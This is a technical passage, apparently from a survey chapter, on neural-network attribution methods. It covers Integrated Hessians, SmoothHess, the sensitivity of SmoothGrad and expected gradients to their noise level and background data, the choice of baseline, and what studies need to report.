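One score per feature cannot show which features act together, or whether they strengthen or weaken each other. Janizek and colleagues faced this problem with a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Integrated gradients ranked the presence of one drug, Venetoclax, as the most important feature, but the drug's predicted benefit varied between samples, partly because of the partner drug. They had to compute a score for each pair of features to find that the network had learned a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which matched separate experimental data.

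### Integrated Hessians

The integrated gradients score $\phi_i(x)$ is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much each feature contributes to it. Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients a second time, to $\phi_i$, and record the score of feature $j$:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i(x)).$$

They call this method Integrated Hessians. For two different features, with $\Delta = x - x'$ as the change from the baseline, it gives

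$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \Delta_i\Delta_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\partial_i\partial_j f(x' + \alpha\beta\Delta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The formula adds up mixed derivatives at points between the baseline and the input, so it can detect an interaction even if the model is flat at the input. A diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ has an extra term with the first derivative. Because integrated gradients is complete, row $i$ of the matrix sums to $\phi_i(x)$, and the whole matrix sums to $f(x) - f(x')$.

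In the exclusive-or network with both features on, Integrated Hessians gave each feature a diagonal entry of 5.48 and an off-diagonal entry of $-5.48$. Each row still sums to 0, the feature's integrated gradients score, but the negative interaction is now visible.

Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal entry as the feature's main effect after its interactions are subtracted, which differs from the independent effect defined earlier. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, all four entries are 1/4, so half of the output lies on the diagonal although neither feature has an independent effect. Applying the exponent rule twice gives a product term $T$ the entries $k_ik_jT/K^2$. All nine entries for $x_1x_2x_3$ are therefore 1/9, so pair entries can also contain the effects of larger groups.

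The sign of an entry is also easy to misread, because a positive interaction between two negative words means that they are partly redundant. In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", a language model had negative interactions between each adjective and "movie", but positive interactions among the adjectives. The output was already close to its minimum, so each further adjective lowered it by less than it would have alone.

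Expected Hessians extends Integrated Hessians to many baselines by averaging it over the background examples, which preserves completeness. Janizek and colleagues describe the method as expected gradients applied to itself, but it reduces to this average because their formula uses the same background example in both steps.

This average recovers information that expected gradients lost in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with correlated backgrounds. With means of 0 and covariance $c$, the off-diagonal entry is $(1 + c)/4$, a quarter of the average joint effect. It rises from 0.05 to 0.25 to 0.45 as the correlation goes from $-0.8$ to 0 to 0.8, while the expected gradients scores fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

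### Replacing ReLU

In a ReLU network, the mixed derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the formula sets every off-diagonal entry to zero. The entries also fail completeness, which requires them to add up to the change in output from the baseline. For the thresholded sum $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the diagonal entries are about 0.15 each and add up to about 0.31 instead of 1. The missing 0.69 comes from the kink at $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

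Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus,

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln(1 + e^{\kappa z}),$$

without retraining. The sharpness $\kappa$ controls how closely the curve follows ReLU. As $\kappa$ grows, the off-diagonal entries for the thresholded sum approach 0.17 and the diagonal entries approach 0.33, so the total is 1 again.

A lower $\kappa$ makes the integral easier to compute. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of path points needed, and the bound grows with $\kappa^2$. But a lower $\kappa$ also changes the model more, because SoftPlus lies above ReLU everywhere, by $\ln 2/\kappa$ at $z = 0$, and later layers receive these shifted values.

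SoftPlus also smooths each unit over a range of its own $z$, not over a chosen distance in the input. If a unit's weights are ten times as large, the smoothing covers a tenth of the input distance, so no single $\kappa$ corresponds to one neighbourhood of the input. The choice of $\kappa$ can greatly affect second derivatives at a point. For the thresholded sum at $(0.4, 0.4)$, the mixed derivative is 0.25 with $\kappa = 1$, 1.05 with $\kappa = 10$, and practically 0 with $\kappa = 100$.

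### SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output instead of its units. Their method, SmoothHess, estimates the Hessian of the blurred model $f_\sigma$, whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates.

Averaging the Hessians at noisy copies of the input doesn't work for a ReLU network, because the Hessian is zero at almost every copy. The average therefore leaves out the jumps in the gradient at the boundaries between linear regions.

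The solution is to differentiate the noise distribution instead of the network. The blurred model's slope in feature $i$ is $\int \partial_i f(z)\,p(z - x)\,dz$, where $p$ is the Gaussian density. Since $x$ appears only in $p$, differentiating with respect to $x_j$ brings down a factor $(z_j - x_j)/\sigma^2$, which is $\varepsilon_j/\sigma^2$. The result is

$$\partial_i\partial_j f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_j\,\partial_i f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

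This is Stein's lemma with the gradient in place of the output. Torop and colleagues prove it for any function with bounded slopes, so it covers ReLU networks. The algorithm follows directly:

1. Draw noise vectors and compute the gradient at each noisy copy, as in SmoothGrad.
2. Multiply every entry of each noise vector by every entry of its gradient, which gives a $d \times d$ matrix per copy.
3. Average the matrices and divide by $\sigma^2$.
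4. Average the result with its transpose, because a finite sample gives a slightly asymmetric matrix.

For the thresholded sum at $(0.4, 0.4)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the slope in $x_1$ is 1 for the 39% of copies above the threshold and 0 for the others. Copies above the threshold tend to have a high $\varepsilon_2$, averaging 0.35. Over all copies, $\varepsilon_2$ times the slope in $x_1$ therefore averages about 0.136, and dividing by $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ gives a pairwise entry of 0.54.

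If the two features instead had separate units, the slope in $x_1$ would depend only on $\varepsilon_1$, and its product with $\varepsilon_2$ would average to zero. SmoothHess can thus separate the functions that had identical SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps:

| Function, with σ = 0.5 | SmoothGrad | SmoothHess, diagonal | SmoothHess, off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 0 | 1 |
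| ½x₁² + ½x₂² + x₁ − x₂ + ½ at (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.4, 0.4) | (0.39, 0.39) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| max(0, x₁ − 0.541) + max(0, x₂ − 0.541) at (0.4, 0.4) | (0.39, 0.39) | 0.77 | 0 |

Torop and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together form a second-order Taylor expansion of the blurred model:

$$f_\sigma(x + \Delta) \approx f_\sigma(x) + \nabla f_\sigma(x)\cdot\Delta + \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\!\top} H\,\Delta,$$

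where $\Delta$ is now a displacement from the input and $H$ is the SmoothHess matrix. For the thresholded sum, this gives $0.19 + 0.39(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) + 0.27(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)^2$. It predicts 1.05 at the point $(1, 1)$, where the network's output is 1, while the linear part alone predicts 0.66. Over the noisy copies, the best linear fit missed 36% of the variance in the output. The best quadratic fit, which has the same first- and second-order coefficients as this expansion, misses about 5%.

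SmoothHess uses the same gradients as SmoothGrad, so anyone who runs SmoothGrad can get SmoothHess with only the extra multiplications. However, the estimate can be noisy. The linear model $3x_1 - x_2$ has no interaction, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 50 noisy copies of the input, the typical error in its off-diagonal entry is 0.45. Subtracting the average gradient from each sampled gradient before multiplying would eliminate this error without changing what the estimate converges to.

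SmoothHess entries are averages too, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. The function $x_1|x_2|$ has mixed derivative $+1$ where $x_2$ is positive and $-1$ where it is negative, so its off-diagonal SmoothHess entry at $(0, 0)$ is 0.

### How well the methods did in tests

Torop and colleagues compared SmoothHess with SoftPlus on a six-layer ReLU network trained to fit $y = Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ was 5, 3, 12 or $-10$ depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, the average interaction is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for all but the smallest noise levels, while the SoftPlus Hessian was close to 2.5 only over a narrow range of $\kappa$. The experiment confirms that SmoothHess weights all directions equally, but it doesn't establish that 2.5 is a good description of a point surrounded by values from $-10$ to 12.

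A more practical test measured how well the local models predict a network's output at random points near an image. The networks were a five-layer one for MNIST, another for FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean squared error for the predicted class's score, within a radius of 1:

| Local model | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |
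| SmoothGrad | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |

SmoothGrad with SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, explained unit and radius, with 4 to 16 times less error than SmoothGrad alone. Its advantage over SoftPlus was small on MNIST, but Torop and colleagues tried over a hundred values of $\kappa$ for SoftPlus and only three of $\sigma$. Some of the gain comes from each feature's own curvature, which is on the Hessian's diagonal, rather than from interactions.

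Torop and colleagues also used the local models to design small changes to an image that would alter the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, changes of size 0.2 left 38.5% of predictions intact with SmoothHess, compared with 42.0% with SmoothGrad alone. At size 1.0, SmoothGrad did better, leaving 0% intact compared with 4.5% for SmoothHess. They suggest that the network may be too complex over such a large area for second-order terms to help.

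The medical example used a network that estimates lung function from breathing curves that clinicians had rejected because of coughing. For a patient who coughed early, the first half-second of the curve interacted most strongly with the plateau the cough caused. This fits what doctors know about coughing, but the comparison covers only two patients. Comparing networks with different convolution filter widths is a more informative check of the method. Interactions appeared mainly between nearby times when the filters were narrow and over longer ranges when they were wide.

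Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on simulated labels with known interactions, because deleting two features removes their separate effects along with their interaction. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions between pairs drawn from ten features. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term in the label by random noise and retrained the network. If a method ranks interactions well, removing them in its order should make the error rise quickly.

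Integrated Hessians outperformed simpler methods, including the Hessian at the input, on all five types of interaction tested. It did about as well as two indices based on Shapley values, but was much faster. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled Shapley index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. In a variant with multiplicative interactions, backgrounds drawn from the training data gave better rankings than single baselines. These tests did not include interactions among three or more features.

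### Different measures give different answers

Computing interactions explicitly still leaves a choice of what to compute. Here are four measures of the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, for the two versions of logical AND introduced earlier:

| Measure | x₁·x₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative | 1 | 0 |
| Joint effect, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians entry, baseline (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
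| SmoothHess entry, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |

Only the joint effect treats the two functions alike, because it uses only inputs where they agree.

With more than two features, an interaction method also needs a way to handle larger groups. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li et al., 2020) uses the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's joint effect over different sets of other features being present. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) applies this and other indices to a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of three bits are 1. If any bit is missing and replaced by a random one, the expected output is 1/2. A pair's joint effect is therefore 0 without the third bit and $\pm 1/2$ with it, so the Shapley interaction index gives $\pm 1/4$. Indices with a separate three-way term give each pair 0.

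Aghilar and colleagues blame using a single signed number per pair. They propose measuring how much of each feature's predictive value is unique, redundant or dependent on other features. But a score of 0 for each pair is reasonable here, because the entire effect involves three bits. The difficulty arises when a method stops at pairs yet must account for the whole output. The Shapley–Taylor index gives 0 here, but it is complete, so it would have to give each pair $\pm 1/6$ if it stopped at pairs.

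Measures can also disagree on real data. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) compares two ways of ranking interactions in a network trained on car insurance data. Both put the same interactions at the top, but in different orders.

### The cost of computing pairs

A full matrix has $d^2$ entries. Torop and colleagues put the number at about $10^{10}$ for an ImageNet image, which would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Their bound on the number of noisy copies needed to estimate the whole matrix to a given accuracy also grows in proportion to $d$. For Integrated Hessians with $k$ path points, Janizek and colleagues report computation of order $kd^2$. Exact Shapley interaction indices take far more computation, since they require around $2^d$ combinations of features.

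Someone who only wants to know which features interact with one particular pixel can compute a single column of the SmoothHess matrix instead of the whole matrix. Before the averaging with the transpose, column $j$ is the average of $\varepsilon_j\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)/\sigma^2$. It is only as long as a gradient map and uses the same gradients as SmoothGrad. VarGrad can help choose the pixel, because no entry in feature $i$'s SmoothHess row can exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{VarGrad}_i}/\sigma$ in absolute value, so the row is not worth computing if the feature's VarGrad score is close to zero.

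*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) also computes only selected rows of the Hessian. The method divides an image into segments, starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score in a segment, and adds pixels whose Hessian entry with it exceeds a threshold. Repeating this from the added pixels builds sets of up to 2,000 pixels. The method took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for integrated gradients. It also leaves out negative interactions, because the threshold keeps only positive entries, and its final scores are never negative.

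Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns, so they used another smooth substitute for ReLU. The formula they print approaches 1 for large inputs, so it resembles the slope of ReLU rather than ReLU itself.

Other recent work reduces the computation needed for Shapley interactions by using the function's structure. For functions that are linear in each feature separately, *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) recovers a pair's index from a polynomial of degree at most $d - 2$, which can be determined from $d - 1$ values, instead of going through every combination of features. *TT-FSI* (2026) uses a related decomposition, the tensor train, for an index that requires all $2^d$ combinations when computed directly.

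Another option is to build the model so that its interactions are easy to read. The insurance network in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* has a layer with a separate term for every pair of features, so the pair terms need no estimation after training. This does not help with a network already trained without such a layer.

Going beyond pairs is possible in principle. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats integrated gradients as an operator that can be applied repeatedly, and applying it three times gives a score for every ordered triple of features. The number of scores grows as $d^3$, and they still mix effects of different orders. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zero, all 27 scores are equal, but only 6 belong to triples that contain all three features, so 78% of a pure three-way effect still appears under smaller groups.

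## How much do the noise level and the background data change the answer?

The user chooses both SmoothGrad's noise level σ and the background data for expected gradients, and neither is part of the model. If a feature ranks first at one setting and third at another, any conclusion that the network relied on it depends partly on the setting.

### Which variation a noise level keeps

Smilkov and colleagues settled on noise of 10% to 20% by looking at maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues looked for a principle in Fourier analysis, which writes the model as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how often the output rises and falls as one pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave's height by its frequency, which exaggerates the fast waves. Averaging over noise shrinks every wave, the fast ones most. What survives is mainly a band of frequencies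 in between. For SmoothGrad-Squared, their formula is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla f(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] \;\propto\; \int \|\omega\|^2\, S_f(\omega)\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}\, d\omega,$$

where $S_f(\omega)$ is the power of the model at frequency $\omega$. The factor $\|\omega\|^2$ comes from the gradient and the exponential from the noise. Their product peaks at a frequency proportional to $1/\sigma$, so doubling the noise level halves the frequency that contributes most.

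They use this formula to prove that changing the noise level can reverse how SmoothGrad-Squared ranks two pixels. In the proof, both pixels have the same total influence, but one acts through a slow wave and the other through a fast one. The fast pixel gets the higher score below a critical noise level, and the slow pixel does above it.

The formula is not exact for SmoothGrad-Squared, as an earlier example showed, and the error matters here. The derivation blurs the gradient and then squares the result, while SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging. Squares cannot cancel, so noise does not remove the fast waves. The band-pass picture does fit ordinary SmoothGrad, whose signed slopes cancel. (For its squared scores, the 8 in the exponent becomes a 4.) The function $\sin(2x_1) + \sin(10x_2) + \sin(50x_3)$ at the origin shows the difference, with one wave per feature:

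| σ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | Formula, scaled to agree at σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 10, 50) | (4, 100, 2500) | (4, 100, 2500) |
| 0.05 | (2.0, 8.8, 2.2) | (4.0, 80, 1250) | (3.9, 61, 0.01) |
| 0.2 | (1.8, 1.4, 0) | (3.5, 50, 1250) | (2.9, 0.03, 0) |

SmoothGrad puts $x_3$ first without noise, $x_2$ first at 0.05 and $x_1$ first at 0.2. SmoothGrad-Squared puts $x_3$ first every time.

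The proposition's conclusion is still true, but for a different reason. An example is $0.2x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ at $(0, 0)$. With σ = 0.5, only 2% of the noisy copies reach the threshold in $x_2$, and the squared scores are 0.04 for $x_1$ and 0.02 for $x_2$. With σ = 2, 31% reach it, and the scores are 0.04 and 0.31. The ranking reverses because many more copies reach the part of the model where $x_2$ affects the output. SmoothGrad's ranking reverses too, with scores of 0.2 and 0.02 at the lower noise level and 0.2 and 0.31 at the higher one.

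Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad-Squared maps for a ResNet-50 on real photographs that look quite different from one noise level to the next. In signed SmoothGrad maps, the values at some pixels change sign as the noise level changes.

### Choosing σ by rule, or averaging over it

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to pick the σ whose frequency band best matches the model's spectrum, as measured by cosine similarity. For Gaussian noise, this means computing SmoothGrad-Squared at several noise levels, adding up the scores at each level, multiplying each sum by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and keeping the σ with the largest result.

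The factor $\sigma^{5/2}$ favours large noise. In a linear model the total never changes, so the rule always selects the largest σ in the search range. It selects a smaller σ only if the scores eventually fall faster than $\sigma^{-5/2}$. The upper limit of the search therefore matters. Mehrpanah and colleagues set it heuristically, raising the noise until the uncertainty of the network's predictions stopped growing and calling that level σ = 1.

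The other remedy, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's score peaks. SpectralLens doesn't depend on a single σ, but its results still depend on the range of noise levels and how they are weighted.

To test the remedies, they removed pixels in order of their scores and recorded the network's confidence. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a good ranking makes it low. The insertion score adds pixels instead, and a good ranking makes it high. (Whether such tests measure faithfulness at all is the subject of the next section.) The deletion scores on ImageNet, for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, were:

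| Version of SmoothGrad-Squared | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| σ fixed at 10% of the pixel range | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| σ chosen for each image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| Averaged over σ (SpectralLens) | 0.169 | 0.149 |

Both remedies helped on the transformer and hurt on the ResNet. Choosing σ also raised the transformer's insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that on Food101, a set of food photographs, the chosen σ adapted to the data and could do better than the fixed one. The main reason to use the remedies is therefore that two people who follow the same procedure get the same map.

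They also compared squared scores with signed ones, and the squared scores usually did better. That comparison is hard to trust because they ranked pixels by the negative of the signed gradient. They negated it because their Fourier formula contains a minus sign, but that sign only reflects how they define the components of the transform, so the average gradient needs no negation.

### The explanation gap

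A larger σ gives a smoother map, but the map then describes a smoother model than the one in use. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the difference the explanation gap. If $\tilde f$ is the substitute model that an explanation method implicitly describes, the gap is

$$\int \sum_i \big(\partial_i f(x) - \partial_i \tilde f(x)\big)^2\, dx,$$

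taken over the training data. The plain gradient map has a gap of zero by definition. For SmoothGrad, the substitute is the blurred model $f_\sigma$. In the thresholded sum $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(0.4, 0.4)$, the gradient is $(0, 0)$, and the squared difference at that one input is about 0.11 with σ = 0.2 and 0.30 with σ = 0.5.

For many methods nobody can write down the substitute model, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy for the gap. They compute the average spatial frequency of each map, which is high for a speckled map and low for a smooth one, and measure how much it changes from the gradient map. A theorem connects this spatial frequency to the model's own frequencies, though only the highest ones. In images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, sharp changes in the model produce speckle in the gradient.

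The averages over 1,000 images, in units of 1/10,000, were as follows. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The small differences in the last column come from rounding.

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Gap (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with smooth units | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
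| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Of the six methods compared with the plain gradient in the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad had the largest gap. Integrated gradients had a gap of only 0.007, but its maps were as speckled as the gradient's. When softplus units replaced ReLU before training, the plain gradient had no gap, and its maps were smoother than SmoothGrad's maps of the ReLU network. However, this replacement produces a different network, and when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the networks until they stopped improving, the smoother ones were less accurate.

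The proxy is much coarser than the definition. Shifting or rotating a map leaves its average frequency unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also means that a map could shift from the dog to the cat and the proxy gap would still be zero. A small value for ResNet-50 is therefore not evidence that SmoothGrad and the gradient highlight the same pixels. SmoothGrad doesn't need a proxy, because its map is the gradient of the substitute. Subtracting the two maps and squaring the difference gives the gap at a given input, apart from sampling error.

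A gap is also sometimes acceptable, because someone who wants to know how a network behaves for slightly different photographs has good reason to study the blurred model. But it is wrong to present the result as a description of the network at the exact input.

### Compared with whom?

The background plays a similar part in expected gradients, whose scores explain the difference between one output and an average output. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, examined the effect for SHAP, using a function that jumps at $x_1 = 0$:

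$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0, \\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 \le 0. \end{cases}$$

In this example, $x_2$ is fixed at 2 and both background features come from a standard normal distribution. The output is 8 for any positive $x_1$, and SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 3.75 whether $x_1$ is 0.1 or 2. Yet a small decrease in $x_1$ from 0.1 would drop the output to −4, while the same decrease from 2 would not change it. SHAP misses this difference because the background values of $x_1$ affect the score only through which side of the jump they fall on.

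Neighbourhood SHAP instead gives each background example a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input. With a bandwidth of 1, feature 1 scores about 4.2 at $x_1 = 0.1$ and 0.1 at $x_1 = 2$.

Expected gradients would give feature 1 a score of 0 everywhere, because gradients don't capture jumps. If a steep slope replaces the jump, the scores are about 4.2 and 1.4. The scores vary with distance because the input's position affects where a line from the background crosses the slope, and the slope's height there depends on $x_2$. But even at $x_1 = 2$, feature 1 gets credit for a change far from the input.

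The right background data depends on the question. A loan applicant may want to know why her score differs from the average applicant's, or why it differs from those of people much like her. The answers can have opposite signs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give an example in which the model's output is at a local minimum but still above the overall average. The ordinary SHAP score is then positive, while the neighbourhood score, which compares the input with similar ones, is negative.

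The bandwidth must also be chosen. As it grows, the scores approach ordinary SHAP scores, and as it shrinks, they all approach zero because the input is compared only with near copies of itself. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which only requires reweighting the model outputs already computed. The same method works for expected gradients if one keeps the scores from each background example. The estimates become noisy when few examples are close to the input, so Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest giving the closest quarter of the examples at most three quarters of the weight.

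### Healthy versions of the same patient

In medicine, the usual baselines can hide signs of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods in medical settings* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where disease can show up as missing pressure. With an all-zero baseline, the diseased region equals the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero.

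They compared several baselines on these recordings, on chest X-rays and on brain scans. One baseline was a healthy version of the same image, produced by a generative model. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the region experts had marked as diseased, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
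| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Expected gradients, 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Generated healthy version (diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Averaging over real images was hardly better than using a black image on the first dataset, no better on the second and clearly worse on the third. Restricting the background to healthy patients changed almost nothing. The generated versions did better because they match the patient in everything except the disease.

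Part of this advantage is automatic. If the healthy version differs from the input only in the diseased region, all the credit goes to that region, whatever the network used, because unchanged pixels score zero. Geiger and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee. But the same property would hide a network's reliance on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray if the generator left the label unchanged. The gradients do contribute something, since the plain difference between the input and its diffusion-generated healthy version had 90% to 97% of its mass outside the marked regions.

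### Baselines defined by the output

All of these baselines are choices about inputs. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the reference by the model's output instead, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method works backwards from the image:

1. Compute the shortest route from the current prediction to equal probabilities, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions (the Fisher–Rao distance).
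2. Change the image in small steps so that its prediction roughly follows this route.
3. At each step, multiply the gradient by the change in each pixel, and add up the products.

On a ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597 on a version of the insertion test that also checks the size of the attributions, compared with 0.443 for integrated gradients. On the ordinary insertion test, it scored 0.492, while BlurIG, a variant of integrated gradients that follows a path of increasingly blurred images, scored 0.563. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the removal tests may favour BlurIG because they filled in pixels with blur.

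More than one image can give the classes equal probabilities, so this condition alone does not determine the baseline. Suppose a two-class model has the log-odds $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Every point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ gives equal probabilities and could serve as the baseline. Following the gradient from $(1, 1)$ leads to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and gives each feature a score of 0.5. If $x_2$ is recorded in units a tenth as large, the same procedure gives scores of about 0.99 for $x_1$ and 0.01 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same scores in either unit.

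For images, Martino and Tschiatschek limit the step size and penalize rough changes, tuning these settings for each network. Without the penalties, the method produced speckled changes to the image and scored worse. They acknowledge that the path depends on how the input is represented and that it can stop before reaching equal probabilities, in which case the scores add up to the difference from the stopping point. Their method therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of baseline with arbitrary search settings. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, draw the opposite conclusion and defend the all-zero input, largely because finding an input that produces a given output is so hard.

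### Inputs that resemble no data

Both SmoothGrad and expected gradients take gradients at inputs that may be unlike any in the network's training data. A noisy copy of a photograph looks grainy. A point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and a point halfway between two patients' scans shows anatomy that no patient has. If all the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two random points is on average only 0.64 from the centre, and the midpoint between opposite points is the centre itself.

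Training does little to constrain a network's behaviour on such inputs. When Mehrpanah and colleagues added increasing noise to ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50 at first became less certain, as it should. Beyond some noise level it became more certain again, although the pictures contained even less information.

The problem is worse for words and DNA, because nothing lies between two symbols. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a line from "good" to "bad" passes through lists that don't represent any word. A DNA network typically reads each position as four numbers $(z_A, z_C, z_G, z_T)$, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The point halfway between A and G is $(0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)$, which doesn't represent any letter.

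Suppose we add the term $5(z_A + z_C + z_G + z_T - 1)$ to such a network. The term is zero for every real sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four slopes at that position rise by 5, and so do their SmoothGrad scores. With expected gradients, the extra term contributes nothing to the sum of the four scores at a position, because the four numbers still sum to 1 at every point on a line between two real sequences. But the way expected gradients divides joint effects between positions still depends on the half-letters along that line, just as the study-room scores depended on half a book.

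One response is to sample only realistic inputs, by filling in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain that this is controversial because features that the model ignores can get credit. For example, if the model is $f = x_2$ and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, then at $(1, 1)$ knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. Under this kind of sampling, $x_1$ therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.4, although the output doesn't depend on $x_1$.

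One argument for using unrealistic inputs is that a model's behaviour off the data is still the model's behaviour. If a network responds to $x_1$ only in combinations that never occur, someone debugging it may still want to find that response. The argument is good for photographs, because a deployed network will meet noisy cameras and odd lighting. It is much weaker for half-letters, because no DNA sequencer will ever produce one, so a score that depends on them reflects a part of the function that can't affect any prediction.

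Drawing backgrounds from near the input is a compromise that keeps the lines short and the mixtures closer to real data, without giving credit to features the model ignores. On four tabular datasets, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real examples from the mixtures that SHAP evaluates. The classifiers did significantly worse when the backgrounds came from close to the input.

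### What a study has to report

Someone who wants to reproduce a set of scores needs more than the name of the method and the model. For SmoothGrad:

- **The noise level and its units.** A σ of 0.1 is a different amount of noise for pixels between 0 and 1 than for pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Some studies set σ as a percentage of each image's own range, which gives low-contrast images less noise. In a table with age in years and income in dollars, a single σ makes sense only after standardising the columns.
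- **How the noise enters.** Mehrpanah and colleagues added noise to the image for SmoothGrad but mixed the two for SpectralLens, so that the image faded as the noise grew. Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range also changes the distribution.
- **The number of copies**, and how much the map changes on a second run with fresh noise.
- **Signs and squares.** The report should state whether the scores are signed, absolute or squared, and whether that step came before or after averaging.

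A study that uses expected gradients should report which background examples were used, how many there were, and how they were selected or weighted. It should also report the number of draws and the gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference those scores are meant to explain.

Researchers using either method should report which output the scores explain (a raw class score, a probability or its logarithm) and whether they explain the predicted class or the correct one. They should also report any change to the network, such as replacing ReLU with softplus, and any processing of the finished map. For example, Geiger and colleagues capped scores at the 99.9th percentile, and Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced pixel values with ranks before computing frequencies.

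The study should also report how its authors chose the settings. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe on a combination of scores that included insertion and deletion, so its later results on those tests are less independent. If a conclusion depends on one feature outranking another, the study should repeat the calculation at several noise levels or with several backgrounds and report the range. Mehrpanah and colleagues' spectral analysis summarizes this variation as one minus the average cosine similarity between the map without noise and the maps at other noise levels.

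## Do the scores identify the features a model uses?

Reporting the settings makes scores reproducible, but they can still be wrong about the model. Nobody can look up which pixels a large trained network used, and if they could, as Hooker and colleagues point out, they would not need an attribution method. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Some of them damage the network or its images and record what changes, while others build small problems for which they know at least part of the answer.

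### Scrambling the network

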